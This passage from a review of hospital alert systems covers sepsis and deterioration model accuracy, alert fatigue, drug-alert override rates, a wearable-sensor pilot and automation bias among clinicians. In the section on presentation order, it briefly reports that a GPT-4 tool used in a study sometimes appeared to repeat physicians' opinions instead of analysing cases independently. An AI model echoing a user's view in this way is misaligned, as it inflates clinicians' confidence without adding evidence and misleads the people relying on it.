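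One advantage of this study is that its model ran silently, so no alert could have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later classified the patient as septic. In the four-system study the alerts were live, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced and all four systems had previously used the older model's alerts.

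Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, reached a less favourable result. They pooled the published tests of Epic's models and found an AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. But every test of the sepsis model in that pool used the first version. Nine of the eleven estimates came from a single study of one hospital network, and the other two came from the University of Michigan. The result is good evidence that the old model performed worse than Epic had reported, but it doesn't show how well the new one works.

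Epic made much the same objection in a statement to the health journalist Anuja Vaidya. It said that the studies were largely of first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model has built-in tools for local tuning and had been "independently validated across four health systems". The objection is fair, but that validation, by Wong and colleagues, also reported a low positive predictive value and a high alert burden. Epic also said that it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally, as the meta-analysis recommends.

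The Deterioration Index, the model behind the Stanford alert, held up better in the meta-analysis, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80 in Epic's own figures. The same trade-off still applies. In a study of seven hospitals that Patel and colleagues included, a threshold of 41 caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of the flagged patients were true cases. At a threshold of 54, 14% of the flagged patients were true cases, but the model caught only 24% of those who deteriorated.

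### Why the results differ between hospitals

Some of the variation comes from differences between hospitals' patients. A study of the first model in nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. In data that Patel and colleagues obtained from the study's authors, the model's AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance, at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.72 at each of the two hospitals with the lowest sepsis rates, which were below 5%.

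As the formula shows, a higher prevalence raises the positive predictive value of any given model. But hospitals with a lot of sepsis also tend to have very sick patients without it, whose abnormal readings look similar, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Dutta and colleagues saw this within one health system, where the AUROC over an eight-hour horizon was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

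Wong and colleagues suggest another reason. Their model did best at the sites where most patients with sepsis already had it in the emergency department, and infections that begin in hospital are harder to predict. A hospital that buys the software to monitor its wards may therefore find that it performs worse there than it does overall.

Local laboratory practice matters too. Epic advises against relying on the newer model's scores in the first hour if there is no complete blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all septic encounters at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Not all of them should count against the model, since an alert could hardly have reached them much before the doctors did, but a hospital that expects 60% sensitivity should know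 they were excluded.

Performance can also change over time at the same hospital. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the first model began to alert far more often at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. A threshold that gave a manageable number of alerts one month could give too many the next, even if no one changed the software.

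### Why the definition of sepsis matters

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a set of rules to the patient's record. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model against three such sets. Sepsis-3, the usual research definition and the one used to train the model, requires suspected infection and organ dysfunction. SEP-1 is the basis for quality reporting by American hospitals. The Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use for surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

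| Definition | Septic encounters | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1 (0.94), but its alerts were correct less often (5.9%) than under Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many cases count as sepsis under SEP-1. A vendor and a critic could therefore describe the same model very differently while both citing accurate figures.

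Sepsis-3 is also a weak standard for judging alerts because researchers usually infer suspected infection from a doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics. If the software correctly flags a septic patient whom nobody treats for infection, the alert counts as a false alarm. An alert would be most valuable for these patients, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not include them.

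### Whether the alert comes before the doctor

The first Epic model included antibiotic orders among its inputs, so its score rose once a doctor had begun to suspect infection. If researchers count those later scores, they credit the model with detecting what the doctor already suspected. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2024) reports on a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults that tested for this problem. The model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues recount that when the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

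The North Carolina study found the same problem. At a threshold of 8, the alert came before the doctor's first order for antibiotics or blood cultures in only 20% of confirmed sepsis admissions. In 65% it came after the doctor had already ordered one of these, and in 15% it never came. Across all the admissions in which the score reached 8, the median alert came about an hour after the order.

The newer model seems to have largely fixed this. When Wong and colleagues ended the prediction window at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC dropped by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Even 1.4 hours would give a nurse time to see the patient.

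Dutta and colleagues are similarly positive, reporting no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their results are a little more mixed. Dropping the scores that followed an order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but keeping only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The study doesn't establish whether the model still picks up some of the doctors' suspicion or whether the drop is a side effect of comparing a narrower and sicker group of patients. Average precision rose at the same time, which fits the second explanation.

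### Counting patients or counting alerts

Even with the same patients, sepsis definition and threshold, the false alarm rate can vary widely depending on when sepsis must occur for an alert to count as correct. In Houston, the first model flagged 7,183 emergency patients in 2023. Its positive predictive value was 7.6% when sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert, and 31.4% when sepsis at any time in the hospital stay counted. The higher figure is of little use to a doctor, because in half of the cases counted as correct, sepsis had begun before the alert appeared.

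Tuttle and colleagues ran a similar test of the newer model at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, without local tuning and at Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. Counted by hospitalisation, 14.5% of alerts were correct. They also checked, for each hourly score, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Only 4% of the positive predictions were correct on this measure, or 24 false ones for each true one.

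Most published figures, including the Michigan ones from 2021, count by patient, which is the natural way to measure whether the software ever flagged someone. But a nurse receives alerts one at a time, and a patient whose score stays high for two days can set off many. In the four-system study, staff would have to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts to find a patient who developed sepsis at some point in the stay, but 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours.

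Hospitals often limit repeat alerts by muting the alert for some hours after it fires. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour mute, the AUROC of the hourly predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced the alerts that would have come closer to its onset.

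### What a higher threshold would cost in Boston

The Mass General Brigham results allow a rough calculation for the newer model. About 1,180 encounters began each day at the system's nine hospitals, and 21.2% of them would have set off an alert at a threshold of 9. Raising the threshold until the model caught only 60% of septic patients would have changed the daily totals as follows.

| Per day, nine hospitals | Threshold of 9 (82% sensitivity) | Higher threshold (60% sensitivity) |
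|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 250 | 104 |
| False alarms | 222 | 83 |
| Septic patients missed | 6 | 14 |

The higher threshold would spare staff about 139 false alarms a day, and the software would miss about eight more septic patients, or roughly one additional miss for every 18 false alarms avoided. The 14 missed patients would have lost an earlier warning, but they were still treated, because the study's definition of sepsis required signs that a doctor had suspected infection. The calculation assumes that staff give each alert the same attention whether there are 104 a day or 250, which is doubtful.

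Dutta and colleagues report that raising the threshold never brought the positive predictive value above 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached, so no threshold would have made an alert more likely to be right than wrong.

They also calculated the model's net benefit, which weighs the cases it catches against the false alarms it causes. The model was worth using only where a false alarm did little harm. The harm is fairly small if a false alarm only sends a nurse to the bedside, but not if it leads to antibiotics. If alerts at either threshold in the table had triggered antibiotics automatically, four to eight patients without sepsis would have received them for each patient with it. This is a stronger reason to keep sepsis alerts advisory than a general preference for human judgement, but it holds only if clinicians keep examining patients when most of the alerts they answer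 are false.

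## Alert fatigue and overrides

Clinicians dismiss a very high share of alerts, and many researchers cite this when they doubt that clinicians can keep examining patients carefully if most alerts are false. However, most of the figures come from prescribing software, and dismissing an alert is not by itself a sign of fatigue.

### Burden, fatigue, alarms and overrides

Alert burden is the number of alerts a clinician or unit receives and the work they cause. Alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by exposure to many of them. A ward can have a heavy burden without fatigue if its nurses keep responding properly to every alert, though they will have less time for other work. Overrides also happen without fatigue, because a doctor may have a good reason to dismiss an alert.

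Alarm fatigue is a related problem with bedside monitors, which sound when a reading such as heart rate crosses a limit. BRINK News' *Thwarting ‘Alert Fatigue’ in Healthcare—and Elsewhere* distinguishes it from fatigue with alerts in the patient's record. It reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 138 deaths related to alarm failures between 2010 and June 2015. Excessive alarms probably caused many of those failures. The lessons may be similar, but the deaths are not evidence about sepsis scores or drug warnings.

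*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians and found no agreed way to measure alert fatigue. Only one review gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts, which measures burden rather than fatigue. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts fired, ten reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

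Ray and colleagues propose measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, then looking for a statistically significant, sustained fall from that baseline after allowing for other causes. A dip during a busy winter would not count as alert fatigue if responses recovered in spring. They call the proposal hypothetical and say it needs testing. It would be hard to apply at a hospital where staff had seen thousands of alerts before anyone recorded a baseline, because the fall might already have happened.

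### Overload and learned disregard

There are two common explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One is overload, where clinicians have so many alerts, or so much other work, that they lack the time and attention to pick out the useful ones. The other is learned disregard, where clinicians learn from experience that an alert is rarely worth reading.

The two explanations predict different patterns of response. If overload is the cause, clinicians should respond less well on busy days and when several alerts arrive together, even to an alert that is usually right, and they should recover when the ward is quiet. If they have learned to disregard an alert, they will ignore it even when the ward is quiet. They should still respond to a different alert with a better record, provided they can tell the two apart.

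*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies of general practitioners' views, found complaints that short consultations left no time for many of the prompts, and doubts about whether the prompts were accurate or relevant.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinics' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while the group as a whole accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

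Each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, so a clinician who gets two more reminders per visit than a colleague is about half as likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer.

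These results count against the simplest version of overload, in which clinicians ignore alerts because they are busy. They are less useful for choosing between overload and learned disregard. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a form of overload because someone has to review and dismiss them. But clinicians also learn from repeats that the alert contains nothing new, so the same finding fits learned disregard just as well. The study also compared different clinicians, and those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Contrary to what overload would predict, clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more of their reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference, perhaps in how many medicines the patients took, explains this result.

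When clinicians had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Habit could explain the difference, but a reminder that does not apply to a patient the first time probably does not apply later either.

Ancker and colleagues call the purest form of learned disregard desensitisation, in which responses to a new alert should start high and then fade. They could test this on only six new reminders. Responses to one peaked early and then fell, but it was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and many of them had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Responses to two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and responses to the remaining three had no clear pattern.

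This is weak evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are very few, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year, so they may have stopped paying attention long before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues describe an earlier trial that did find a decline. Doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might qualify for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

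Other studies disagree about the effect of volume. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages to health professionals, in which each additional message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Random assignment makes this good evidence that volume can impair recall, but not that it affects decisions about patients. In a study of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time. Yet an influential review found no relationship across studies between how many alerts clinicians received and what share they overrode. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* used a better design for this question, following a single depression-screening alert while a health system introduced competing ones. Ray and colleagues cite it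 and Ancker's study as finding an inconsistent and nonlinear relationship between the number of alerts and the share accepted.

Prescribers who receive the most alerts seem to override a larger share of them. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Of the 584 prescribers, 40 received more than 20 such warnings each over three years. They overrode 90.5%, compared with 70% among everyone else. Twenty warnings in three years is hardly an overload, so these prescribers had probably learned to disregard them. But reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, so if these prescribers had concluded that the warnings were worthless, they were mostly wrong.

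The time prescribers spend on drug alerts is unlikely to cause fatigue, and the interruptions may matter more. In one study, prescribers closed most pop-up alerts in under three seconds, and the typical prescriber spent less than a minute a month on them.

A lower override rate does not by itself show that clinicians are reading alerts more carefully, though hospitals sometimes treat it as proof that they have cured alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues mention one hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it switched off irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The rate can fall this much without any change in pharmacists' behaviour. Suppose they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital switches off 500 of the overridden alerts, they still accept 70 and now override 430 of 500, or 86%. The pharmacists do still benefit from having fewer interruptions.

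### How often prescribers override drug alerts

Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), according to the most recent pooled estimate. It comes from a review of 44 studies by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. A meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%. Nearly all the variation between those 16 studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so an average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

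These override rates are calculated per alert, and most prescriptions don't trigger one. In an outpatient study of about two million medication orders, the software issued 157,483 alerts, or one for every 13 orders. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, which is 53% of the alerts but only 4% of the orders. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of 600 overrides to be appropriate.

The averages in that study don't show the large differences between types of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, tabulates these differences.

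| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Drug not on the approved list | 85% | 57% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although nearly all the allergy overrides were right and nearly all the kidney overrides were wrong. Kidney overrides were also rarely appropriate at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. Reviewers there judged about 60% of overrides appropriate overall, but only 2% of those involving kidney function.

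Ray and colleagues use the outpatient study to show how override rates might help identify fatigue. If fatigue alone explained the overrides, clinicians should dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. These prescribers did not, so they may instead have underestimated how serious the interaction alerts were. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly might help more than cutting the number of alerts. The reasoning is sensible, but similar rates would not prove fatigue, since several types of alert might all be poor.

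The contrast was even sharper in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in a study that Poly and colleagues also reviewed. Clinicians there overrode 97% of kidney alerts, 97% of dose alerts and 92% of interaction alerts, but only 2% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. The researchers thought the alerts for older patients might have been the most specific to the patient. This pattern fits learned disregard and is difficult to explain by general exhaustion, because clinicians still responded to alerts they found relevant.

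### Why clinicians say they override

The reasons clinicians record for overriding alerts are less informative than they look. According to Poly and colleagues, the most common are "will monitor" and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that "will monitor" provides little insight into fatigue. A doctor may choose it after considering the risk and ordering a follow-up blood test, or just to close the window. In the Boston units, clinicians did not have to give a reason for overriding an interaction alert, and gave one only 28% of the time.

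Even a more specific override reason can be right for one kind of alert and wrong for another. Researchers checked overrides that prescribers had justified as "inaccurate warning" and found that 40 of 48 allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with none of the 15 interaction overrides.

The patient's record explains some other overrides. Of the 248 overrides in Boston where the drug exactly matched a recorded allergy, 99 involved acetaminophen (paracetamol), but only 10 of those involved a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The rest involved allergies to combination pills, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, where the other ingredient could have caused the reaction. Similarly, when a doctor switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software often counted the old drug as still active and warned about giving both. A doctor who dismisses such an alert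 has taken into account something the software missed.

### What an override rate can and cannot prove

On the hypothetical ward of 100 patients, staff could reach the same override rate by dismissing mostly wrong alerts or by dismissing the correct ones too. Real drug alerts can be correct much less often than the alerts on that ward. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, researchers reviewed 382 drug alerts from August 2019 to June 2020 and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure is probably lower than for drug alerts in general. Suppose, at a similar rate, that two doctors each receive 100 alerts, of which 7 are correct, and each overrides 90. Doctor A reads every alert, while Doctor B overrides nine in ten without looking.

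| | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert (7) | Useful warning heeded: A 7, B 1 | Useful warning missed: A 0, B 6 |
| Incorrect alert (93) | Needless change: A 3, B 9 | Sensible dismissal: A 90, B 84 |

Both doctors override 90% of their alerts, but Doctor A has missed no warnings that mattered, while Doctor B has missed six of seven. The share of overrides that were appropriate doesn't distinguish them very well either. Reviewers would approve all of Doctor A's overrides and 93% of Doctor B's, because nearly every alert is wrong and even a doctor who dismissed alerts at random would usually be right.

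The two doctors differ in the share of correct alerts they followed, which was 7 of 7 for one and 1 of 7 for the other. To calculate this share, researchers have to review the alerts that clinicians followed as well as those they overrode. The study of 382 alerts reviewed both, covering 200 overridden and 182 followed. Most studies of appropriateness sample only the overrides.

AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a study in which clinicians overrode 81% of drug-allergy warnings for hospital patients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. The clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed only about 3 of every 100 warnings, so the high override rate was not a sign of harm here. But the result does not show that the clinicians were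 attentive. If only 3 or 4 of every 100 warnings were correct to begin with, the clinicians missed most of those.

Sampling can also make clinicians look worse than they are. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care and sampled overrides only from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Even in this group, reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In the rest, patients faced risks such as serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin) or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

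"Correct" is a simplification, because an interaction warning can be accurate and the override still appropriate, for example when the patient needs both drugs and the doctor will watch for the side effect. Reviewers judge which overrides are appropriate, and their criteria vary between studies. This is probably partly why O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

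### Harm after an override

Few researchers have followed patients to see what happened next. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

In the Boston intensive care study, one of the more careful ones, two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides against criteria fixed in advance and found 82% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those judgements, then looked for injuries that the drug could have caused. They found 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

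The absolute numbers were small. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 adverse events followed. Reviewers considered only four of them definite. Thirty-six of the events were a prolonged QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but may cause no symptoms. Some researchers would not count it as an injury.

In one much worse case, a patient arrived with a heart tracing that was already abnormal in this way. Clinicians overrode a warning about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the patient's HIV drug ritonavir. They were also giving the antipsychotic quetiapine. The patient went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Reviewers rated the connection with the override as possible.

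Other studies mostly agree, but with smaller effects. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), an AHRQ PSNet summary of a study that drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, reports only seven adverse drug events in the sample reviewed. These events were more likely after mistaken overrides. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events after 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that doctors should never combine. With only 43 cases, however, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

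The most worrying result is that clinicians overrode most alerts for the most severe interactions. In a study at an academic health centre, a new record system let clinicians click past alerts for drug pairs that experts had earlier designated for hard stops, and they did so 87% of the time. Reviewers judged just one of those 193 overrides appropriate. Across all the high-priority interactions in the study, adverse events followed 9.4% of the inappropriate overrides that led to a patient receiving the drug, compared with 4.3% of the appropriate ones. These results cast serious doubt on the assumption that clinicians will pick out the few alerts that matter, and they are a reason to consider a decisive alert when a warning is almost always correct.

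These comparisons do not establish how much harm the overrides caused. Reviewers call an override inappropriate when the drug looks dangerous for that patient, so those patients were at higher risk from the start. Some might have come to harm even if the doctor had followed the alert.

Trials that compare care with and without alerts avoid this problem. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials and one other study, with 43,413 patients in all. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did, but did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they targeted. The odds of an adverse interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. Death rates did not differ significantly either.

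Most of the alerts may not have been worth following, so overriding them did little harm. Or the alerts could have prevented injuries if clinicians had not dismissed so many of them. The trials cannot show which explanation is right, because they measured alerts and overrides together. Either one is a problem for advisory drug alerts as hospitals now use them. Hospitals should remove the worthless alerts if those are the majority, but make good alerts harder to ignore if clinicians are missing them.

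### The BioButton pilot at UC Davis

An alert can also fail because nobody can tell what it means. UC Davis Health in Sacramento, California, tried the BioButton, a wearable sensor, on patients in its bone marrow transplant and cancer services. Worn on the chest, the sensor continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, and software looks for signs of deterioration. The maker, BioIntelliSense (2023), announced the launch jointly with the hospital and called the programme "transformational".

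*AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026), published in Scientific American, describes what happened next, largely through Melissa Beebe, a nurse who had worked there for 17 years. The alerts, which Beebe called "vague," indicated that a patient's vital signs had changed but gave no specifics. She often followed up alarms and found nothing wrong, while keeping her own mental list of patients who worried her.

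Beebe had asked for a formal discussion before the rollout, as her union's contract allowed. Nurses wanted to know how well the device worked on different body types and how quickly they should respond. She says managers had few clear answers, though they told nurses the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that the first signs of such a stroke are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient, none of which the device measures. By the time heart rate and breathing change, the patient may be close to death.

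UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses were spotting the sickest patients faster than the device did. The hospital told the magazine in a statement that it had run the device alongside its existing monitors and had not adopted it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

This account comes mostly from one nurse, a union representative who had doubts from the beginning. Neither she nor the hospital says how many alerts there were or how many were false. But in its own explanation, the hospital agrees with her on the main point, that the alerts added little to what staff already had.

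Beebe's complaint is about alert burden: she responded and got nothing for it. Nothing in the account shows that nurses stopped responding, which would be alert fatigue. In Manila Bulletin's report on nurses and AI, she says of alerts in general, without naming a device, that it is "hard to even tell when it's accurate and when it's not". Vague alerts add to the burden because the nurse has to examine the whole patient to find out what the alert was about. They also make it harder to learn which alerts deserve attention. A nurse who knew that an alert was about temperature could compare it with the last reading and with the patient's drugs. With only "vital signs have changed", the nurse has to treat every alert alike or ignore them all.

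The same device can burden staff differently in different hospitals. According to KFF Health News, Houston Methodist Hospital sends BioButton readings to nurses in a 24-hour control room or at home, so the bedside nurse is not the first to sort through them.

### From drug alerts to risk scores

Most research on overrides concerns drug alerts that follow fixed rules, so it is unclear how much of it applies to machine-learned warnings of sepsis or deterioration.

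AI alerts are certainly wrong often enough for clinicians to learn to disregard them. Stanford Medicine (2024) reported that about 20% of the patients flagged by its deterioration model in testing went on to have the event it predicted. Staff reactions were positive overall, but some were concerned about alert fatigue. A nurse who finds that four in five alerts are false has good reason to expect the same of the next one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss true alerts. That explanation does not depend on how the software produced the alert. The finding on repeat alerts probably applies as well, since risk scores also produce them for the same patient.

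Learning to ignore alerts could do more harm when the alerts come from a risk score. The Boston clinicians could ignore alerts about kidneys and still respond to those about older patients, because each alert named its subject. Sepsis alerts tend to look the same whether they are right or wrong. If nurses learn to ignore them, they have no obvious way to identify the correct ones except by going to see the patient, which fatigue makes them less likely to do.

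A prescriber can dismiss a drug alert in three seconds, but a nurse who takes a deterioration alert seriously has to walk to the bedside, take readings and perhaps call a doctor. Ten such alerts in a shift could take hours. Overload may therefore matter more on wards than the research on prescribing suggests.

Override rates for drug alerts cannot be applied to deterioration alerts. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided on a prescription, and the doctor has to click something to continue, which leaves a record. A deterioration alert requires new work, and a nurse can ignore it by doing nothing. If the nurse closes the message and then goes to check on the patient, the software may record a dismissal even though the nurse responded correctly. A policy that staff must answer every alert can also hide fatigue, because a fatigued nurse will probably still answer, but with a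 more superficial check. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Schellmann that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but that bedside staff had to evaluate every one.

There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians are right to override alerts from predictive models. Three of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues collected cover such models, including one on sepsis and one on deterioration. All three report how often clinicians accepted or overrode the alerts, but none reports whether the overrides were appropriate.

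A hospital could try to detect alert fatigue by taking the patients who deteriorated after an alert and tracking from month to month how many of them a clinician examined within half an hour. A sustained fall in that share would be fatigue on Ray and colleagues' definition, provided that staffing and the mix of patients had not changed. But the count would leave out patients whose deterioration a nurse prevented by responding early, because their records show that they stayed well and the alert looks like a false alarm. Drug alerts mostly avoid this problem, because a reviewer can judge from the chart whether a warning was justified, even if the doctor heeded it and no harm followed.

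## Whether clinicians judge independently of the alert

Clinicians who read every alert can protect patients from the software's mistakes only if they also form their own judgement. AHRQ notes that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, an assumption that "does not always hold true".

Clinicians can take an alert into account and still judge independently. A nurse who becomes more worried about a patient after a correct warning has used it well. But the nurse's judgement adds nothing if a wrong warning would have caused the same worry and led to the same treatment.

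Automation bias can make clinicians act on wrong advice (a commission error) or fail to act because no warning came (an omission error). Experiments that show clinicians wrong advice measure only commission errors, because omission errors happen when a score is low or an alert is missing.

Commission errors, in which clinicians follow incorrect computer advice, can affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning* (an article on language models in infectious disease consultations) cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

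### Time pressure, authority and order

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have.

Accepting an alert takes less time than checking it, so time pressure favours acceptance. A nurse with four minutes to spare can open the sepsis orders in a few seconds, but would need all four minutes to count the patient's breathing and look at a wound. For much the same reason, FDA presumes that clinicians cannot review urgent advice. Experiments often give clinicians several minutes per case, and so may understate the problem on a busy ward.

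Clinicians can come to defer to software after seeing it be right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

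A sepsis alert that is usually false will rarely build up a record like that. Clinicians may still treat it as authoritative because the hospital bought it and wrote a protocol around it.

The order of presentation matters because a clinician who sees the software's answer first may reason from it instead of from the patient. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American physicians and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. They randomly assigned sessions so that physicians either consulted the AI from the start or wrote down their own answers before seeing its analysis.

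Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. These results do not show that the order is harmless, because the AI scored 87% by itself, so relying on it usually helped. The trial did not test what happens when physicians start from a wrong answer.

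The transcripts suggested that the software did not always judge independently either, although Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. If the software merely repeats a physician's opinion, it can make the physician more confident without adding any evidence.

### The 2023 vignette study

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians notice when a model is systematically wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive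 pulmonary disease was a cause.

Clinicians judged two cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy, which was 73.0%. They judged six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

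| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

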